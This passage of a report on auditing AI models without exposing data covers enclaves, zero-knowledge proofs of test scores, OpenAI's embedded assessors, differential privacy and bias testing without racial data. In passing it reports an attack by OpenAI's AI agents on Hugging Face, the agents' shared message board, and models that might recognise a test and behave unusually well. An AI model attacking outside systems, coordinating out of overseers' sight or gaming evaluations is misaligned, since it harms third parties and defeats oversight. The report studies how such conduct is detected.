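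AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of Google's code was too complicated to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI accepted parts that nobody outside Google had inspected. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services both signed and checked the attestation. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source. This seems acceptable for a test of a small commercial model, but an auditor who suspected Google of cheating would want another company to run the hardware.

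Ordinary programming mistakes can also defeat the hardware's protections. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in Meta's enclave system, eight of them serious enough to let an attacker bypass its privacy guarantees. It also describes how the problems were fixed, but an enclave built for a single audit may never get such a thorough review.

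Google published no safety score from the pilot, and AVERI's report to the company was confidential, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. The enclave protected the benchmark and the weights, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the test used real people's conversations. A hospital could use the same design to test a model on patients' records, but it would need to trust the enclave much more, because a leak of records can't be fixed by writing new ones, as a leak of test questions can.

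### Proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof can replace trust in the hardware with mathematics. In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues use such proofs to show that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score. An audit based on this idea could work as follows:

1. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights.
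2. The auditor reveals the test questions.
3. The company runs the model and proves, for each answer, that it came from the committed weights.
4. It also proves that the answers add up to the stated score. Anybody can then verify the proofs.

The company must commit to a model before the auditor reveals the questions, because otherwise it could train a model to answer them. Since the company then sees the questions, the auditor needs new ones for each new model, so the method suits benchmarks that can easily generate more. It works poorly for private conversations because the company running the model has to read them.

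The computation is heavy but no longer unreasonable for a medium-sized model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 questions would take 250 hours on one machine, or about a day on ten. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion weights would need about 19 hours per question.

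The proof lets the auditor check the calculation without trusting the company or a chip maker. If another language model grades the answers, the company has to prove that model's work too. The proof doesn't show that the questions were good or that customers receive the committed model. It also can't show whether a model recognised the test and behaved unusually well.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

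An older solution is to give a few outsiders access on the condition that they keep what they see confidential. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

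METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can test intermediate versions of the model, read transcripts from the run and examine the records of OpenAI's monitors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

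According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning and many old transcripts. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on requests for more access. It pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work.

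Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, and Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes similar terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

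Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

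These restrictions mainly protect the company. Neither Transluce's terms nor the list of resources that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement mentions user data. To its credit, OpenAI doesn't use its customers' privacy as an excuse, since the terms refer openly to intellectual property. But the list includes training data, and OpenAI trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out, so an assessor who reads training transcripts may see real people's words. OpenAI and the assessors should tell users whether this can happen and whether anyone redacts the text first.

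### Questions that can be fixed in advance

Enclaves and proofs work best when an auditor can write down the question before seeing the data. An enclave can establish how often a model gives harmful answers to 5,000 secret questions, or whether customers get the model that passed. A remote query can count how often a known kind of misconduct appeared in last month's conversations. The parties can agree on a program for each of these tasks, check it and run it again next year, so automated systems should handle them wherever possible.

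Other questions change as the auditor learns more. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR at OpenAI's offices, and MINT Research reports that they reconstructed the AI agents' shared message board from about 1,300 transcripts in six days. An auditor could hardly have written a query for the board before knowing that it existed. The agreed scope did not let the researchers investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training. People also have to judge whether a company took a warning seriously, by reading documents and talking to employees.

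Auditors can use the two approaches in sequence. GPT-5.1's habit of using its browser as a calculator was hard to anticipate, but once somebody has described it, a classifier can look for it. An auditor could explore a small set of conversations from people who had consented, define the problem, and then run the classifier as a remote query on a million private conversations. Suppose 2,000 of them show the habit. Differential privacy with ε = 0.1 per conversation would add noise to the count, but the reported number would be within 30 of the true one 95% of the time, an error of at most 1.5%.

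The classifier's mistakes matter much more. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, it adds about 1,000 false alarms to the 2,000 real cases, and the auditor sees only a total of about 3,000. To correct the total, someone has to read some of the flagged conversations. A random sample of 200 would show the share of false alarms to within about seven percentage points, so the auditor would need to read 200 private conversations instead of a million.

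## Testing for discrimination without collecting sensitive attributes

An auditor who reads chatbot conversations can judge whether the answers were harmful, but usually can't tell which ethnic groups the users belong to. Auditors of systems that rank job applicants or approve loans have the same problem. Suppose a hiring model rejects 10% of qualified white applicants and 20% of qualified Black applicants. An auditor can't measure this difference without knowing or estimating the applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law and company policy often discourage employers from recording.

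### What companies know about their users

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies, about using demographic data to look for bias. Almost all said that getting this data was a serious obstacle. Their companies generally knew customers' age and gender, but few outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance had data on race, so most did not try to test for racial bias.

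The law was only part of the reason. Few of those interviewed, most of whom worked in the United States, thought the GDPR made such tests impossible. But legal teams had adopted its principle of collecting no more data than necessary and preferred to avoid the risk. They also worried that a company that found discrimination and didn't fix it would have produced evidence for a lawsuit. Other companies feared bad publicity if they asked customers about race. A company that doesn't want to find out whether its system discriminates can therefore give privacy as its reason for not testing.

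Rules on collecting sensitive data can also differ between similar products. US law forbids discrimination in mortgage, credit card and car lending. Mortgage lenders must collect data on applicants' race, but credit card and car lenders generally may not ask about it, except through voluntary surveys.

### Guessing ethnicity from names and addresses

US lenders and regulators often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

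P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Census tables show how people with each surname divide into groups and what share of each group lives in each area. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, give invented examples. Somebody named Diaz in one Californian postcode has an 81% probability of being Hispanic. For somebody named Washington in a Puerto Rican postcode, it is about 90%.

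Reasonable guesses about individuals can give very wrong answers about groups. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), Chen, Kallus and colleagues imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 loan applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live. A threshold method assigns each person to the likelier group, so everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as A. A weighted method counts each of them as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B.

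The table shows the percentage-point gap in approval rates between A and B. The first two lending policies and their threshold estimates come from Chen and colleagues, and the other figures follow from the same arithmetic.

| Lending policy | True gap | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
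| Favour the rich neighbourhood, but favour B slightly within each | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Approve everyone in A and nobody in B | 100 | 40 | 16 |

The threshold method wrongly counts differences between neighbourhoods as differences between groups. The weighted method avoids this, but it can't detect a bank treating neighbours differently because of their race. In the last row, the bank rejects every member of B, yet the estimated gap is only 16 points.

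Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million real mortgage applications. They knew the applicants' race, so they could check guesses based on location alone. The threshold method overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted method understated them. Requiring a probability above 90% before assigning anyone to a group excluded 63% of applicants. US regulators had used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and critics argued that it exaggerated the discrimination. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing the results.

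*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) measured the error on voters in North Carolina, where the electoral roll records race. The true gap between black and white voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, while the usual weighted estimate was 24.1. The paper's improved method gave 48.5, but it assumes that surnames have no effect of their own on the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. That assumption may be reasonable for voting, but it fails for a hiring model that marks some applicants down because of their names, which is one of the things an auditor would most want to detect.

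Weighted estimates usually err by making gaps look smaller, so a large estimated gap is fairly good evidence of a problem, while a small one is much weaker evidence that a system is fair.

### Why noise hides small groups

Even if people state their ethnicity, publishing the test results can expose them. If a company has only one applicant from some group, an exact error count for that group reveals whether the model made a mistake about that person. Differential privacy prevents this by adding noise to the count.

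One person can change a count of errors by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8 errors. The noise has the same scale for every group, so it affects the error rate more in smaller groups, where the count is divided by a smaller number. The table compares this noise with the ordinary uncertainty of a random sample when the true error rate is 10%, if the auditor may publish the size of each group.

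| People in the group | Standard deviation from privacy noise | Standard deviation from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 400 | 0.71 points | 1.5 points |
| 4,000 | 0.07 points | 0.47 points |

At this error rate, privacy noise and sampling error are equal for a group of about 90 people. In larger groups, privacy noise matters less than sampling error, so an auditor loses little by accepting it. In a group of 40, the two together could easily hide an error rate twice as high as everyone else's.

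Small groups are common once an auditor combines attributes. Andrus and colleagues point out that five attributes with four options each produce 1,024 combinations. If 41,000 people were spread evenly over them, each combination would contain only 40. Repeated tests make the problem worse, because dividing the same privacy budget among ten versions of a model makes the noise in each test ten times as large, or 28 errors in a group of 40.

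*SoK* reports that minority groups often face greater privacy risks than the majority, so they most need the protection of added noise, but noise also distorts results most for small groups. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, it may already be less accurate for these groups, and noise in the audit could hide that loss of accuracy. Collecting data for longer helps because it increases the sample from each group. An auditor could also examine exact counts for the smallest groups in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

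### Keeping the attribute from the company

A company could test for discrimination without holding the sensitive data itself if people gave their ethnicity to a third party, which would receive the model's decisions from the company and calculate the error rates. One outside adviser told Andrus and colleagues that such an organisation could also make the company commit publicly to using the data only for fairness tests. But people would have to trust the third party and its security, and if it needed to run the model itself, the company would have to trust it with the model. Andrus and colleagues add that the third party would have to decide which groups to compare and what to do about any unfairness it found, so a company could use the arrangement to avoid responsibility.

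*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) replaces the trusted third party with secure computation between the company and a regulator. Each person splits their sensitive attribute into two random-looking numbers and sends one to the company and the other to the regulator, as in the two-server methods for federated training.

A simplified version shows how the company and the regulator can count errors. Suppose a model has wrongly rejected three people, two of whom belong to a minority, so their attributes are 1, 0 and 1. The three people choose the random numbers 83, 27 and 45 and send them to the regulator. Each person then subtracts their random number from their attribute and sends the result to the company. Numbers wrap round at 100, so the company receives 18, 73 and 56. After wrapping, the company's numbers add up to 47 and the regulator's to 55. The two totals add up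 to 102, which wraps round to 2, the number of minority members among the three.

The full protocol also hides the model from the regulator. It can do three things:

- Certification: the two sides check whether a model meets a fairness rule, and the regulator keeps a fingerprint of the approved model.
- Training: they train a model that meets the rule without either side seeing the sensitive attributes.
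- Verification: a person who doubts a decision can ask the regulator to check that it matches the approved model's decision.

On five real datasets, the largest with 65,536 people, certification took less than a second on a laptop and training took between 1 and 111 minutes. These were simple models that add up weighted features, and a large neural network would take far longer. The fairness rule compared how often each group got a favourable decision, but Kilbertus and colleagues expect similar methods to work for rules that compare error rates instead.

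Small groups caused trouble here too. One dataset had seven sensitive attributes, one of which applied to only ten people in the training data. When the researchers tightened the fairness rule for all seven, the model tended to give everyone an unfavourable decision, which treated people equally but made the model useless.

The privacy guarantee fails if the company and the regulator combine their numbers. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that a regulator has no reason to do this. That is plausible for an independent agency, but people who fear the state may disagree. A company could also get one model approved and use another, and would be caught only if somebody challenged a decision on which the two models differed.

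### LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta

Three large companies have built systems to measure racial disparities among their users. Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe LinkedIn's system in detail and compare it with the other two. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes Meta's system, which Meta also uses to correct how it distributes advertisements.

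| Company | Source of the information on race | Who takes part | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | BISG, plus a voluntary survey | Two teams inside LinkedIn | Secure computation; noise added to survey answers |
| Airbnb | A research partner's estimate of perceived race | Airbnb and the outside partner | Encryption; each record must look like several others |
| Meta | BISG | Meta's ad system and a separate tool | People processed in batches; noise added |

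Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race, and those who did aren't a random sample. LinkedIn therefore calculates race probabilities for other members when it runs a test, encrypts them immediately and keeps only the totals. Members can opt out. The company considered adding noise to each survey answer before storing it, but rejected this because its database would then have held false ethnicities for some members.

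LinkedIn's computation protects members from curious employees, but the company controls both sides of it, so outsiders still have to trust LinkedIn to choose the right tests and report the results. Relying on probabilities may also make gaps look smaller than they are, although the survey answers could help correct this.

Airbnb measures how often guests of different perceived races succeed in booking. An outsider's guess at a guest's race may suit this purpose better than the guest's own answer, because a host who discriminates is also reacting to a guess.

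### What European law allows

Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on the list. The exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest recognised in law. A company can't simply cite its own legitimate interests, as it can for ordinary personal data.

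The EU's AI Act originally added an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a, on 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

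- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner.
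- It records why it strictly needed the data.

The European Commission had proposed to require only that the data be "necessary". Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored the stricter test of "strictly necessary". The EU's data protection authorities had asked for this in January, according to the National Law Review.

The first condition may require a company to try other tests first, such as sending a hiring model pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name. The ban on access by other parties is a bigger problem for oversight, because it seems to prevent a company from using this exception to give the data to an outside auditor. It is unclear whether receiving the random-looking numbers in Kilbertus and colleagues' protocol would count as access. An auditor could instead ask people for explicit consent to use their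 data. Because the company must delete the data, anyone repeating the test a year later may have to collect it again.

The exception permits tests but doesn't require them. High-risk systems will have to be checked for bias, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 4a expressly creates no such duty for other systems.

A separate proposal would change the GDPR itself to allow some incidental use of sensitive data in developing and running AI systems, and *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* notes that the data protection authorities want its scope clarified. Member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a news page of the German site netzpolitik.org, but the proposal is not yet law. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a trade union study warning that the proposal would weaken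 workers' data rights. Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by using their right to request their data, so privacy law can also help people hold a system's operator to account.

### Does collecting the data endanger people?

A list of people by ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation is dangerous because thieves could publish it, a company's later managers could use it to target customers, and a government could demand it. Some of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed doubted that their own companies would use such data only for fairness tests. Encryption doesn't fully answer these concerns, because companies can also cite it to justify learning more about people, as in the deal between Google and Mastercard.

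Statistics can also do harm without identifying anyone. Andrus and colleagues describe a dispute over racial data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Opponents argued that, unless governments were committed to reducing health inequality, the figures would mainly lead people to blame disadvantaged communities for their own illness.

A system can discriminate by ethnicity even if nobody records it, because other information, such as an address, can stand in for it. Removing the attribute then hides the discrimination from auditors without stopping it. In one healthcare organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced this to a shortage of information about sepsis in Spanish, which they could not have done without a record of patients' languages.

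This reply is convincing when someone intends to act on the results, and much less so when a company collects the data first and looks for a use later. Andrus and colleagues recommend that companies set a clear goal and decide who can act on the findings before collecting any data, and that they involve the people concerned. Yew and colleagues cite a good precedent in Boston, where employers have used secure computation several times to measure pay gaps by race and gender. The organisers announced beforehand which data they would use and exactly what they would calculate.

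A company can also reduce the danger by asking fewer people. Some of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed had collected racial data only in small studies, where participants gave informed consent and were paid. With a sample of 4,000 people from each large group, a company could measure an error rate of 10% to within about one percentage point, so it doesn't need to record every customer's ethnicity. But if the people who refuse to answer differ from those who agree, the sample will be biased in much the same way as LinkedIn's survey.
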